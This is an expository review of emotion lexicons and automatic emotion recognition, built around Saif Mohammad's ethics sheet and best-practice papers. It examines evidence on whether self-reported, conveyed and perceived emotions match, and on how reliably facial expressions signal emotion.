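# Good practice in building and using emotion lexicons and automatic emotion recognition

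## Emotion lexicons, emotion recognition and the principles proposed for them

An emotion lexicon is a list of words with the emotions that people associate with them. A typical entry gives a word, an emotion category such as joy or a dimension such as pleasantness, and a score for how strongly the two are linked. Researchers and companies use these lists to estimate the emotional content of large amounts of text, such as a year of social media posts or a whole novel. The lists are part of a wider field called automatic emotion recognition (AER), which includes any computer method that estimates emotion from text, speech, faces, movement or bodily signals. Other AER methods use models trained on labelled examples, and some more recent ones use large language models.

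*Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) lists criticisms that recent commercial and governmental uses of the technology infringe privacy, exploit vulnerable groups and, on some accounts, amount to pseudo-science. Saif Mohammad, a research scientist at the National Research Council Canada (NRC), has built many of the emotion lexicons in common use. Between 2020 and 2023 he published three documents that set out principles for building and using such tools.

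### What a lexicon contains

An association is a looser link than a definition. Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective Use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons*, gives the example of *dejected*, which denotes sadness because sadness is part of its meaning, and *failure*, which only connotes sadness because the idea tends to bring sadness with it. People associate both words with sadness, so both belong under that heading in a lexicon. If the lexicon marks each word only as associated or not, both have the same entry for sadness, and a user who sees only the scores cannot tell which word names the feeling and which suggests it.

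Connotation matters because people often express emotion without naming it. Mohammad writes in *Mapping the Emotional and Social Dimensions of Language*, slides for a 2026 talk on the NRC lexicons, that earlier lists concentrated on words that denote emotions. Such a list would miss *party*, which people associate with joy although it does not mean joy.

Scores are mainly either binary or real-valued. Binary labels show whether an association exists, usually as 1 or 0. They suit questions about how often a type of word occurs, such as whether a larger share of tweets contained loneliness words during the Covid-19 pandemic than in the years before. Real-valued scores show the degree of association. In WorryWords, an NRC lexicon of anxiety that runs from −3 (calm) to 3 (anxious), *suffocative* scores 3.00, *manic* 2.41, *riskily* 1.72, *ceramic* 0.12 and *lullaby* −2.79. A binary anxiety list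 would probably give *manic* and *riskily* the same label.

Many real-valued lexicons score words on three dimensions instead of named emotions. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from sluggish to active, and dominance from controlled to in control. The scheme goes back to the 1950s, when the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words between pairs of opposites such as good and bad or heavy and light. They then applied factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying scales behind many ratings. The psychologist James Russell later found similar dimensions in words for emotions. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) gives an example of each dimension: *banquet* has higher valence than *funeral*, *nervous* has higher arousal than *lazy*, and *fight* has higher dominance than *delicate*. The dimensions are largely independent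 of one another. The instructions to raters give *flower* as an example of a positive and inactive word, *murderer* as negative and active, and *tyrant* as negative and strong.

Four resources come up repeatedly in the literature:

- **Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW).** Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang published this list of just over 1,000 words in 1999. Raters scored each word for valence, arousal and dominance on a nine-point scale, and the entry is the average of their answers. Other researchers have since adapted it for Dutch, German and Spanish.
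- **Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC).** This is a program with its own dictionary, popular in psychology. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective for the analysis of large online datasets*, describe its output: the program assigns words and short phrases to psychological categories and reports the percentage of a text that falls under each.
- **NRC Emotion Lexicon.** Mohammad and Peter Turney released it in 2010, after collecting judgements from a large number of online workers. It has binary labels for 14,182 words, as Mohammad, in *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons*, records, covering positive and negative sentiment and eight emotions: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. About 60% of the words are neither positive nor negative.
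- **NRC Valence, Arousal and Dominance (VAD) Lexicon.** The first version, from 2018, scored about 20,000 words from 0 to 1. The latest release, version 2.1 of March 2025, has about 55,000 entries with scores from −1 to 1.

The growth of the VAD lexicon shows how quickly a word list can become outdated. The new version adds about 25,000 words, and Mohammad (2025) explains in *Breaking Bad* that he wanted to include terms that had become more common since 2018, such as *quarantine*, *deepfake* and *gaslighting*. The release also includes about 10,000 phrases, because the emotion of an idiom is often hard to predict from its separate words. (The 2026 slides give the number of phrases as 20,000, but the NRC's list of lexicons shows version 2.1 as the newest.) For the 2018 version, raters compared words with one another, while for the additions, raters scored each term separately on a seven-point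 scale.

Some lexicons are built automatically. The NRC Hashtag Emotion Lexicon, with 16,862 words, was computed from tweets whose writers had tagged them with words such as #anger or #sadness. Builders of automatic lexicons usually assume that a word is more strongly linked to an emotion the more often it appears near words already known to express that emotion. Automatic lexicons can cover more words and include specialised vocabulary, but some words appear near emotion words only by chance, and Mohammad warns that these lexicons may be less precise than those with human ratings.

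### How automatic emotion recognition works

In the simplest method, a program looks up each word of a text in a lexicon and reports a summary, such as the percentage of anger words or the average valence. It does not account for how the words fit together. In "The party was a failure", it would find one word associated with joy and another associated with sadness, and would score the sentence as mixed, although the sentence describes a disappointment. Mohammad therefore concedes that lexicon-only methods are not very accurate on single texts. He recommends them for broad trends across many texts, where such errors are more likely to even out.

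To train an emotion classifier, developers decide which emotions to recognise, collect texts or recordings, ask people to label some of them, and fit a model to the patterns that go with each label. They then test the model on labelled examples they did not use in training. The inputs can be almost anything that varies with emotion, including written words, tone of voice, facial expressions, gait, skin conductance, breathing and the force of a touch.

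Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, trace how emotion recognition systems have changed over two decades. At first, engineers designed features by hand, extracted them separately from each type of input, and combined either the features or the resulting decisions. These models were compact and fairly easy to interpret, but they missed subtle variations. Deep learning replaced the hand-designed features with representations that a neural network learns from data. Accuracy improved, but each system was still largely limited to the inputs and answer format it was trained on, such as picking one of six emotions from a video of a face.

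Multimodal language models loosen this restriction. Separate encoders convert an image, video, sound recording or bodily signal into a form that the language model can process together with a written instruction. The model then generates its answer as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the instruction, the input and the answer so far. Depending on the instruction, the answer may be an emotion label, a set of valence, arousal and dominance scores, a choice from a list, or an explanation of why a speaker seems angry. Wu and colleagues report that such models now perform about as well as specialised systems while handling a wider range of tasks. Their survey includes work up to October 2026. It covers facial expressions, speech and music, conversations, posts that combine images with text, recordings of brain activity, and related problems such as sarcasm and humour.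 In the survey, AER stands only for *audio* emotion recognition.

Emotion lexicons are still used despite these changes, partly for practical reasons. Users can see exactly which words produced a score, and they need little programming skill or computing power and no labelled training data from the relevant domain. *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons* (Mohammad, 2022) attributes the especially wide use of lexicons outside computer science to these advantages. Developers also use lexicon scores as one of several inputs to trained models.

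Typical uses fall into a few areas:

- **Public health:** studies of loneliness, depression, stress and well-being through people's posts, and tools that help patients keep a record of their moods for a clinician.
- **Commerce:** tracking what customers think of a product from reviews and social media, and making virtual assistants respond less clumsily.
- **Literary study:** following the emotional course of a novel or of one character in it. One offshoot, TransProse, turns the emotion words of a book into piano melodies.
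- **Government:** gauging public opinion on a policy, or checking how people respond to official messages during a pandemic.

Police, military and intelligence agencies also use AER, for example to track how groups of people feel about a government. Mohammad describes this use as controversial and says that listing an application does not mean he endorses it.

In all of these areas, "the emotion in a text" may refer to what the writer feels, what the writer tries to convey, what readers think the writer feels, or what readers feel themselves. A system built to measure one of these can easily end up being used for another. Much of the advice in Mohammad's three documents is meant to prevent this.

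### Three documents on good practice

The 2020 paper is the shortest, and Mohammad wrote it for people who are about to use an existing lexicon. It sets out eleven considerations, including missing words, words with several senses, rater biases and translation errors, and adds some practical tips. One tip is to look up the most frequent words in the texts being studied and delete any entries that do not suit those texts. Mohammad discloses at the outset that he created several such lexicons, but he expects most of the points to apply to other people's lexicons as well.

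The ethics sheet is much broader. A companion article, *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (Mohammad, 2021), proposed this new type of document, which sets out the ethical considerations for a whole AI task before anyone builds a system for it. Researchers already had datasheets, which describe a particular dataset, and model cards, which describe a particular model. Mohammad saw several weaknesses in relying on these alone. The people who write them have a conflict of interest, since they want others to accept and use their work. The text can become boilerplate. The documents are also written after the dataset or model is built, which is too late for anyone to decide against building it.

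Some questions concern the task itself rather than any one system. Before building software that infers personality from a person's writing, one can ask whether there is enough credible science behind the attempt, which theory of personality to rely on, and how others might misuse the result. Mohammad compares an ethics sheet to a survey article because a few careful ones could serve many developers.

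The sheet for AER, published in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2022, applies this idea to emotion. It contains fifty considerations in five groups: ten on task design, thirteen on data, eight on method, ten on impact and evaluation, and nine on privacy and social groups. Its main readers are the researchers, engineers and teachers who work with AER. It deals mainly with written text, though many of the points also apply to faces and voices. Mohammad declines to say in general whether anyone should build such systems. He answers "No" when asking whether machines can ever infer a person's true emotional state, but he thinks they can infer some small aspect of it, or of what the person is trying to convey, well enough to be useful in some contexts.

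The third document, *Best Practices*, appeared at a computational linguistics conference in 2023. Mohammad calls it a reframed and expanded version of the 2020 paper. Its main addition is advice for people who make lexicons as well as for those who use them. Its 22 practices cover a lexicon's design, annotation (the collection of ratings), entries and application, in that order. Nine of the eleven points from 2020 return as numbered practices, often in nearly the same words. The distinction between denoting and connoting an emotion moves to the introduction. None of the 22 practices repeats the warning about errors in automatic translation, a curious omission given that the NRC distributes machine translations of its main lexicons in over 100 languages.

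All three documents are voluntary guidance, unlike the laws that now restrict some uses of AER, and Mohammad does not present them as settled. He describes the ethics sheet as "one perspective amongst many", says he does not speak for the field, and invites dissent. He published an early draft as a blog post and revised it after comments from other researchers. He acknowledges that he had relatively little access to developers of commercial sentiment analysis systems for the 2023 paper, so it may have missed considerations that matter in their work.

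Mohammad both made the VAD lexicon and wrote the general principles for judging it, which is close to the conflict of interest that he found in datasheets. *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* (Mohammad, 2025), the lexicon's home page, lists the ethics sheet and the 2023 paper as the lexicon's own ethics and data statements. In his favour, he is frank in these documents about the faults of his lexicons, including clearly wrong entries and low scores for certain social groups, and he has released the raters' individual answers where he could. His dual role matters more when assessing the evidence for the principles. Many of them rest on argument or on a synthesis of other people's research, but the 2023 paper also cites experiments for its technical advice on how to phrase the question to raters, how to collect fine-grained scores and how much text a reliable trend requires.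 Mohammad co-wrote the main experimental studies it cites.

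## Felt, conveyed, perceived and evoked emotion

The first consideration in the ethics sheet is whether a project should measure felt, conveyed, perceived or evoked emotion. Researchers other than Mohammad ran most of the relevant experiments, so his dual role matters less here.

### One message under five framings

*Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) describes an experiment in which people wrote about an event that had caused them a particular emotion, and other people guessed the emotion from the text. One participant wrote, "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt." Most readers inferred sadness, but the writer had felt proud. The sad interpretation went with a lack of control over the situation, and the proud one with being in control. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) reports that the full collection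 has 6,600 descriptions, and that five readers guessed the emotion in each of 1,200 of them.

The ethics sheet explains its framings with an imaginary writer, Sara. If Sara had posted the funeral sentence, "the emotion in the text" could mean any of the following. The pride and the sadness come from the experiment, and the other answers are illustrations.

| Framing | Answer for Sara's post | Closest data |
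|---|---|---|
| Felt: what Sara feels | Pride | Sara's own report of her feelings |
| Conveyed: what she tries to express | Perhaps pride, perhaps only the news | A label or hashtag that she gives the post |
| Perceived: what a reader thinks she feels | Sadness | Labels from outside annotators |
| Evoked: what the reader feels | Sympathy, or a memory of another funeral | Readers' reports of their own feelings |
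| Emotionality of the wording | Unpleasant, because of *funeral* | Scores from an emotion lexicon |

A system that returned "sadness" would be right about perceived emotion and wrong about felt emotion. The ethics sheet lists further tasks, such as inferring Sara's attitude to a product or the feelings of someone she mentions. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) argues that giving a whole text one emotion, without specifying who has it, oversimplifies texts that involve several people.

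### Which data capture which emotion

Most datasets capture perceived emotion, because people other than the writer supply the labels. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compares its own dataset with 14 earlier ones, and outsiders labelled 13 of those. The exception is a survey in which people described events that had made them feel one of seven emotions. A system that scores well on the other 13 has learned to predict what readers perceive. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) argues that if readers are systematically wrong about the writers, the score will overstate how well the system detects what the writers felt.

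Writers choose hashtags such as #anger themselves, but Mohammad classes them as evidence of conveyed emotion, since people may not feel what they choose to display. Smirnov and colleagues used more than a million posts from TalkLife, where people share emotional experiences and tag each post with a mood. They treat the tags as the writers' own reports of their emotions, but the same caution applies, because the tags are public and a writer may choose one partly for its effect on others.

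Emotional wording can sometimes serve as a proxy for a writer's attitude. Angry words in a kettle review probably express anger about the kettle, but in a film review they may only describe the plot. Mohammad notes that systems have trouble telling these two uses apart.

To measure evoked emotion, researchers have to ask readers how they themselves feel. *Persona-E²* (2026) traces a series of datasets, several built from news, that record how a text makes people feel. The answers depend on the reader as well as the text. For example, the same post about a disputed policy may please the policy's supporters and anger its opponents.

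### The principle against claiming to determine emotional states

Mohammad concludes that AER systems "should not claim to determine one's emotional state" from speech, writing, facial expression or gait. At best, he writes, they capture what someone is trying to convey or what others perceive, and they often get even that wrong. He is somewhat more open to using them to track trends across many texts, as one source of evidence among several.

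Mohammad argues that nobody could capture a person's full emotional experience, even with access to every electrical signal in the brain. Language offers some view of the mind, and he considers it better evidence than the face, but no research shows that it reveals all or even most of an emotional state. People express the same emotion in different ways, and the same words can express different emotions in different contexts. People cannot fully determine one another's emotions, or even their own. Mohammad also asks whether it is ethical to determine such a private state, an objection that would apply even to an accurate system.

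These steps give three possible reasons for the principle, and how long it should hold depends on which reason justifies it. If the problem is the current rate of error, the principle should lapse once systems improve. If the problem is that researchers can check results only against self-report, it should last until someone finds a better standard. If outward signs cannot reveal emotions even in principle, it should hold permanently.

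### How well outsiders recover what authors report

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotion labels writers gave their own social media posts with labels from outsiders. The 123 writers were social media users in the United States, balanced as far as possible by age, gender and race. They supplied 729 posts from the previous year and labelled each with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three of them matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these traits. Five language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also labelled every post.

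The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of an outsider's labels that match the author's) with recall (the share of the author's labels that the outsider found). Macro-F1 averages this score over all the labels, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. A score of 1 means complete agreement.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1, 28 labels | Macro-F1, 7 broad groups |
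|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators matched to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Unmatched annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The models did better than people mainly because they found more of the authors' labels. They also tended to assign more labels, and their precision was no higher than the matched annotators'. People did slightly better when they shared the author's background, but telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. Scores rose when Li and colleagues merged the 28 labels into seven groups but remained low, so confusion between similar emotions such as joy and excitement explains only part of the disagreement.

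Agreement was best where authors used explicit words such as "happy" or "thank you", and poor where the text gave few clues. One author used a smiley when introducing a pet dove called Toki, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts that seemed emotional to everyone else.

Li and colleagues describe the post authors' labels as reports of private states, but they asked the authors which emotions each post *expressed*. The study therefore measures the gap between conveyed and perceived emotion, and does not directly test whether outsiders can tell what authors feel. Newer models have replaced all five that the study tested.

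In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked separately about felt and expressed emotion in 7,200 posts combining text and images, collected from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland. Each person recalled an event that had caused a given emotion, supplied the post they had written about it, and labelled the emotion the event caused and the emotion the post expressed. The main felt and expressed emotions differed in about 10% of posts, from 2% for posts that expressed joy to 15% for disgust. This suggests that expression is usually a fair guide to feeling, at least in posts that people write about an emotional event. Mismatches could be more common in posts in general, because the design leaves out people who felt something strongly and posted about something else.

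Three readers tried to identify the expressed emotion in each of 1,440 of these posts. Their majority answer reached a macro-F1 of 0.48 across six emotions. A model trained on the authors' labels reached 0.51, and Qwen3-VL, a small multimodal language model without that training, reached 0.49. Individual readers agreed more with each other (0.57) than with the authors (0.47). For posts where felt and expressed emotion differed, readers and the trained model both scored more than 0.2 lower.

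Much of the difficulty came from information missing from the posts. Bagdon and colleagues had authors and readers describe the event behind each post. Readers scored 0.34 in the quarter of cases where the descriptions were least alike and 0.61 in the quarter where they were most alike. Training the model on the authors' descriptions instead of the posts raised its score from 0.51 to 0.60.

### A customer-service experiment

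In a Wizard of Oz experiment, participants believe they are dealing with a machine, but a person secretly operates it. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) used this method to collect customer-service chats in Dutch. Each of 179 participants acted out 12 invented scenarios with a supposed chatbot, such as a problem with an airline or a phone company. The operators tried to steer each chat towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. Afterwards, the participants labelled their own messages from the first chat, and three outside annotators labelled the same messages.

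Labat and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.61 among the outside annotators but averaged 0.21 between participants and annotators.

Gratitude shows the difference most clearly. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which messages expressed it (0.96). Yet of the messages that the participant or the annotator labelled as grateful, both did so in only 28%, and only the annotator did in 56%. This is probably because annotators relied on phrases such as "thank you", which customers also write out of politeness. By contrast, participants reported relief, fear and admiration in many messages where annotators did not. High agreement among annotators is therefore weak evidence that they have identified what the writer felt.

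Some of the gap may arise because only the annotators were trained in the labels. The participants were playing a role, and more than four in five were between 18 and 26, so the exact figures may not carry over to customers with real complaints.

### Newer models and reports of feeling

A 2026 competition tested systems against people's own ratings of how they felt. US service-industry workers answered "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of words, then rated their own valence and arousal. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came first overall, which was based on GPT-5. Its estimates correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, where 1 is a perfect linear match. A simpler baseline model reached 0.56 and 0.30.

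These results are better than the older studies would suggest, but the conditions were favourable. The writers were deliberately describing their feelings, which people seldom do in a product review or an email to a colleague. For some writers, the system also had earlier entries with their ratings as examples, which largely accounted for its strong result on arousal.

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports a similar correlation for valence, 0.67, for a companion agent that drew on people's accounts of their day. The correlation for arousal was only 0.24. For a word-based method, the correlations were 0.32 for valence and 0.02 for arousal, so word scores alone were a poor way to estimate an individual's state.

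A speech model can agree with observers about a speaker's arousal far more than with the speaker, even though tone of voice ought to help with arousal. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' labels of podcast recordings and tested them on other recordings. On one set of unscripted monologues, the audio model's agreement on arousal was 0.48 with observers and 0.03 with the speakers' own ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For valence, most models' agreement with the speakers' ratings was about 0.3.

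Agreement on valence was much higher, at about 0.6 to 0.8, when the content mattered personally to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues see this as a promising way to tell when a system's estimate will match a self-report. However, a language model assigned the scores for personal significance, and the best result came from the same model's valence estimates. The researchers checked only a tenth of the significance scores by hand and call for expert annotation.

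### The limits of self-report

All of these studies use people's own reports as the standard, and Shu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that self-report remains central to research on felt emotion. They hid the emotion words in over 33,000 Reddit posts whose writers had named their feelings, then had 14 language models guess the missing words. The models seldom guessed the exact word. However, the hidden word is only what the writer chose to post, and another word might have described the feeling equally well.

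Another weakness of asking writers to label their own emotions is that it relies on memory. Mohammad notes that people are poor at recalling how they felt over the past week or month, and in the study by Li and colleagues, writers labelled their own posts, which were up to a year old. Bagdon and colleagues warn that faulty recall and a wish to give socially acceptable answers may distort the accounts they collected from writers.

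The timing and setting of a self-report can also change how well it agrees with observers' ratings. In the monologues that El-Tawil and colleagues used, speakers rated themselves straight after speaking, and their arousal ratings did not agree with those of observers (−0.04). In a second dataset, actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and agreement was 0.56. The researchers think the later ratings probably explain the difference. People who watch themselves on video have the same evidence as an observer, so their reports may partly describe how they looked and sounded. But the second dataset was also acted, so it is hard to tell whether the acting or the later ratings explain the higher agreement.

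Some reports are careless, but researchers have no sure way to identify them. Li and colleagues judged that 9.2% of the labels writers gave their own posts had no reasonable basis in the post. They kept these labels because a label that looks wrong to a reader may still match what the writer felt.

### What the principle rests on

Error rates currently support Mohammad's principle, but they vary too much with the task to justify it on their own. Smirnov and colleagues re-examined a dataset of short event descriptions, each written about a named emotion. Readers choosing among seven options were wrong only about a quarter of the time. Error rates are also evidence against human judges, who did worse than the models in the study by Li and colleagues.

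Missing information is a more lasting obstacle. If Sara's post does not show that she organised the funeral well and was pleased about it, a better model cannot detect her pride from it. The model could make a better guess from her earlier messages or history, but collecting these would intrude further on her privacy.

Developers have no standard beyond self-report, which limits what they can claim even for a very accurate system. If a system predicted people's reports perfectly, its developers could claim that it predicts what people will say they feel, but they could not show that it detects the feeling itself, since it would reproduce any mistakes in the reports. A bodily measure would not easily solve this, because researchers would first need to establish which feeling it indicates, probably by asking people.

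The argument from the nature of emotion would prove the most, but it is the least secure. Mohammad may well be right that nobody can capture a person's *full* emotional experience, but few applications need that. A call centre wants to know whether a customer is angry, and Mohammad accepts that machines can usefully infer some aspects of emotion. To rule out detecting anger as well, he would need to show that it has no outward signs reliable enough to identify it, which depends on a disputed theory of what emotions are.

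The evidence therefore best supports the principle as a rule about what developers may claim for individual cases. A developer whose system learned from outside annotators can claim that readers would probably perceive Sara as sad. To make claims about how Sara would describe her own feelings, the developer would need to test the system against self-reports from similar people writing in similar circumstances.

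## Essentialism about emotions and words

Whether anger has outward signs reliable enough to identify it depends partly on what anger is. Essentialism about emotions is the view that anger, for example, is a fixed inner state that is the same in every case. Researchers disagree about how much instances of anger have in common, though few, if any, hold this strict view. Users of emotion lexicons can make a similar mistake about words by treating the joy that people associate with *party* as a permanent property of the word.

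### Four theories and the labels they imply

Mohammad advises developers to consider which theory of emotion suits their project when they choose what to label. His ethics sheet describes four theories, and each would lead to a different kind of dataset.

The psychologist Paul Ekman developed basic emotions theory from cross-cultural research that began in the 1960s. As *From seeing to showing* recounts, he argued that happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise exist in all cultures and have universally recognisable expressions, and that more complex emotions are combinations of these. Current supporters accept that expressions vary. They think expressions of anger, for example, cluster around a typical face, with lowered brows, wide eyes and tight lips, and they attribute departures from it to outside influences, such as social rules about when to show anger. The theory implies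 that a dataset can use the same short list of emotion categories for every culture, and that each clear case has one correct label.

Dimensional theory replaces emotion categories with scales, usually valence, arousal and dominance. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, and differ mainly in dominance, because an angry person usually feels more in control than a frightened one. Numerical labels capture gradual changes well, but two quite different experiences can have nearly the same scores.

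According to appraisal theory, an emotion arises from how a person evaluates an event, such as whether it is welcome and within their control. This explains why the same event affects people differently, and why the writer who organised her aunt's funeral could feel proud. A dataset built on this theory would record these evaluations alongside or instead of emotion names. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) extend the idea to faces in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*. They argue that particular appraisals produce particular parts of an expression, and that observers infer the appraisals before they settle on an emotion. Critics ask whether emotions can also arise without appraisal.

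In her theory of constructed emotion, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett proposes that the brain constructs emotions from bodily signals and experience of the surrounding world. A word such as *anger* then groups instances that may have little in common physically, since one angry person may scowl and another smile. A fixed list of labels fits this theory poorly, because each label's meaning would depend on the situation and the culture. Mohammad suggests using this model or the dimensional one to predict behaviour or health, but he does not explain what labels a dataset of constructed emotions would contain.

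### Why machine learning settled on a few categories

Mohammad attributes the popularity of basic emotions in machine learning mainly to the cost of labels, since basic emotions theory lets researchers focus on a few emotions. The theory appealed even more to researchers working with images because it linked each emotion to a facial expression. They could photograph someone posing a scowl and label the picture "anger" without finding out how the person felt.

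The practice spread well beyond Ekman's followers. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that some of their earlier experiments used posed photographs with one fixed face per emotion. They also quote Microsoft's 2018 description of a face-analysis product, which listed emotions such as anger and contempt as "universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Lexicons show the same influence. The NRC Emotion Lexicon uses the eight emotions that the psychologist Robert Plutchik proposed as basic.

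### How often faces match emotions

An app that labels a scowling person as angry relies on p(anger | scowl), the probability that a scowling person is angry. Most experiments measure the reverse, p(scowl | anger), which is how often angry people scowl. Barrett and colleagues set out four criteria that the evidence must meet before anyone can infer an emotion from a face, and reviewed the research on six common emotions.

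| Criterion | Question about a scowl | Evidence from spontaneous expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do people usually scowl when they are angry? | Weak |
| Specificity | Do people seldom scowl when they are not angry? | Largely unknown |
| Generalizability | Do the results hold across situations and cultures? | Limited, with no studies in small, remote societies |
| Validity | Was the person really angry? | Almost never tested |

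The reliability figures come from a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected face appeared in 22% of emotional events, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the strength of an expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31. Barrett and colleagues call rates of 20% to 39% weak evidence and rates of 70% or more strong evidence. They adapted these thresholds from a 1999 article co-written by Dacher Keltner, a prominent defender of universal expressions, so they did not choose the standard to favor their own view.

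A facial expression with low reliability can still be informative. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett estimates that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry. Suppose that people are angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowl in 25 of those. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 900 moments, that adds 45 scowls without anger, and only 36% of all scowls indicate anger. If they scowl in just 1% of the other moments, the figure rises to 74%. How well a scowl indicates anger therefore depends heavily on how often people scowl when they are not angry, which most studies do not report.

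Many people regard the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of genuine happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced one. Whether a winner was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the winner reported being.

Validity is harder to establish because researchers need an independent way to know that someone is angry, and no bodily measure can provide one. Skin conductance, for example, may rise, fall or stay the same in anger. In a 1983 study, babies scowled when an experimenter took a cookie away, and the researchers concluded that babies could express anger. Members of the same team later decided that such movements showed general distress.

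People's facial expressions match the expected ones more closely when they pose an emotion than when they feel it. A system trained on posed photographs may therefore learn what people believe an angry face looks like.

### The case for shared expressions

Defenders of universal expressions have relied mainly on the emotions observers see in faces. In a HuffPost article, Keltner and a co-author cite Ekman's research in New Guinea, where people who had seen few outsiders and no media portrayals of emotion recognised the same emotions in photographs as people elsewhere. According to the article, researchers have replicated nearly 200 times the finding that people in very different cultures can match faces to emotion words. Keltner also took part in a study in which people in rural India and the United States described faces in their own words.

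How much people agree on the emotion a face shows depends strongly on the method used to test them. In industrialised countries, Barrett and colleagues rate agreement as moderate to strong when people choose from a list of emotion words, but only weak to moderate when people use their own words. In small, remote societies, studies since 2008 have found less agreement than earlier ones. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for example, read the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to show fear as a threat. Even complete agreement would show only what emotion people perceive in a face.

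Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, describe a much larger study of everyday behaviour, which they conducted with Keltner and others. They trained a neural network to label facial expressions and applied it to six million public videos from 144 countries. Other networks identified the context, such as a wedding or a sporting event. Sixteen kinds of expression had distinct associations with contexts around the world. Faces that people associate with awe, for instance, appeared more often in videos of fireworks. For half the videos, the researchers identified the context only from titles and descriptions, so the faces could not influence it. The pattern in these videos was similar.

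The 12 world regions in the study shared about 70% of the associations between expressions and contexts. This figure measures how similar the regions are, so it cannot be compared with the 22% in the review. If triumphant faces appeared in a tenth of sports videos in every region, the regions would agree closely even though most of the videos showed no such face.

The study also had no data on what the people in the videos felt. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reports that English-speaking raters in India chose the training labels from a list of emotion words. Barrett objected that this could build the raters' beliefs into the model, and contrasted labels such as "anger" with descriptions such as "scowl". Alan Cowen, the first author, agreed that facial movements do not show what somebody is feeling and said the researchers did not claim to infer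 it.

Later work answers some of these objections. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from 4,659 photographs and rate their meaning in their own languages. The raters no longer came from one country, and a neural network found 28 distinct dimensions in their answers, but these still describe perceived emotion. (The study came partly from Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-sensitive software.)

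*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to studying felt emotion. It analyses 45,231 videos of people's reactions, from North America, Europe and Japan, and reports 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Patterns found across thousands of videos may still be a poor guide to what one person's face expresses.

Facial expressions of the same emotion still vary when the context is specified. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examines photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Those three results give basic emotions theory some support, although the actors may not have felt the emotions they portrayed.

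The evidence about faces does not settle whether emotions such as fear are universal. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that an emotion can have evolved without a facial expression of its own, because showing an emotion to others is useful only in some circumstances. For example, envy and regret appear to have no unique expression. A researcher can therefore believe that all humans share a capacity for fear without believing that a camera can detect fear.

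Mohammad goes further than his evidence when he writes in the ethics sheet that many tenets of basic emotions theory "stand debunked". He relies partly on a review by Barrett and colleagues, who state that it is not a referendum on the theory. A few lines earlier, he says more cautiously that the universality of some emotions and their fixed link to facial expressions are discredited or in question. The evidence against a fixed link is strong, while universality is better described as in question. The 2023 paper keeps only the more cautious wording.

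### The word "basic" and physiognomy

Mohammad still considers it reasonable to use categories such as joy and fear, because people often talk about their emotions in these terms and many languages have words for them, even if individuals understand the words somewhat differently. This is a good reason for systems meant to predict conveyed or perceived emotion, since their labels need to match the concepts people use, whether or not each concept corresponds to a distinct brain state. Mohammad asks developers not to call these emotions "basic" unless they mean to endorse the theory of basic emotions.

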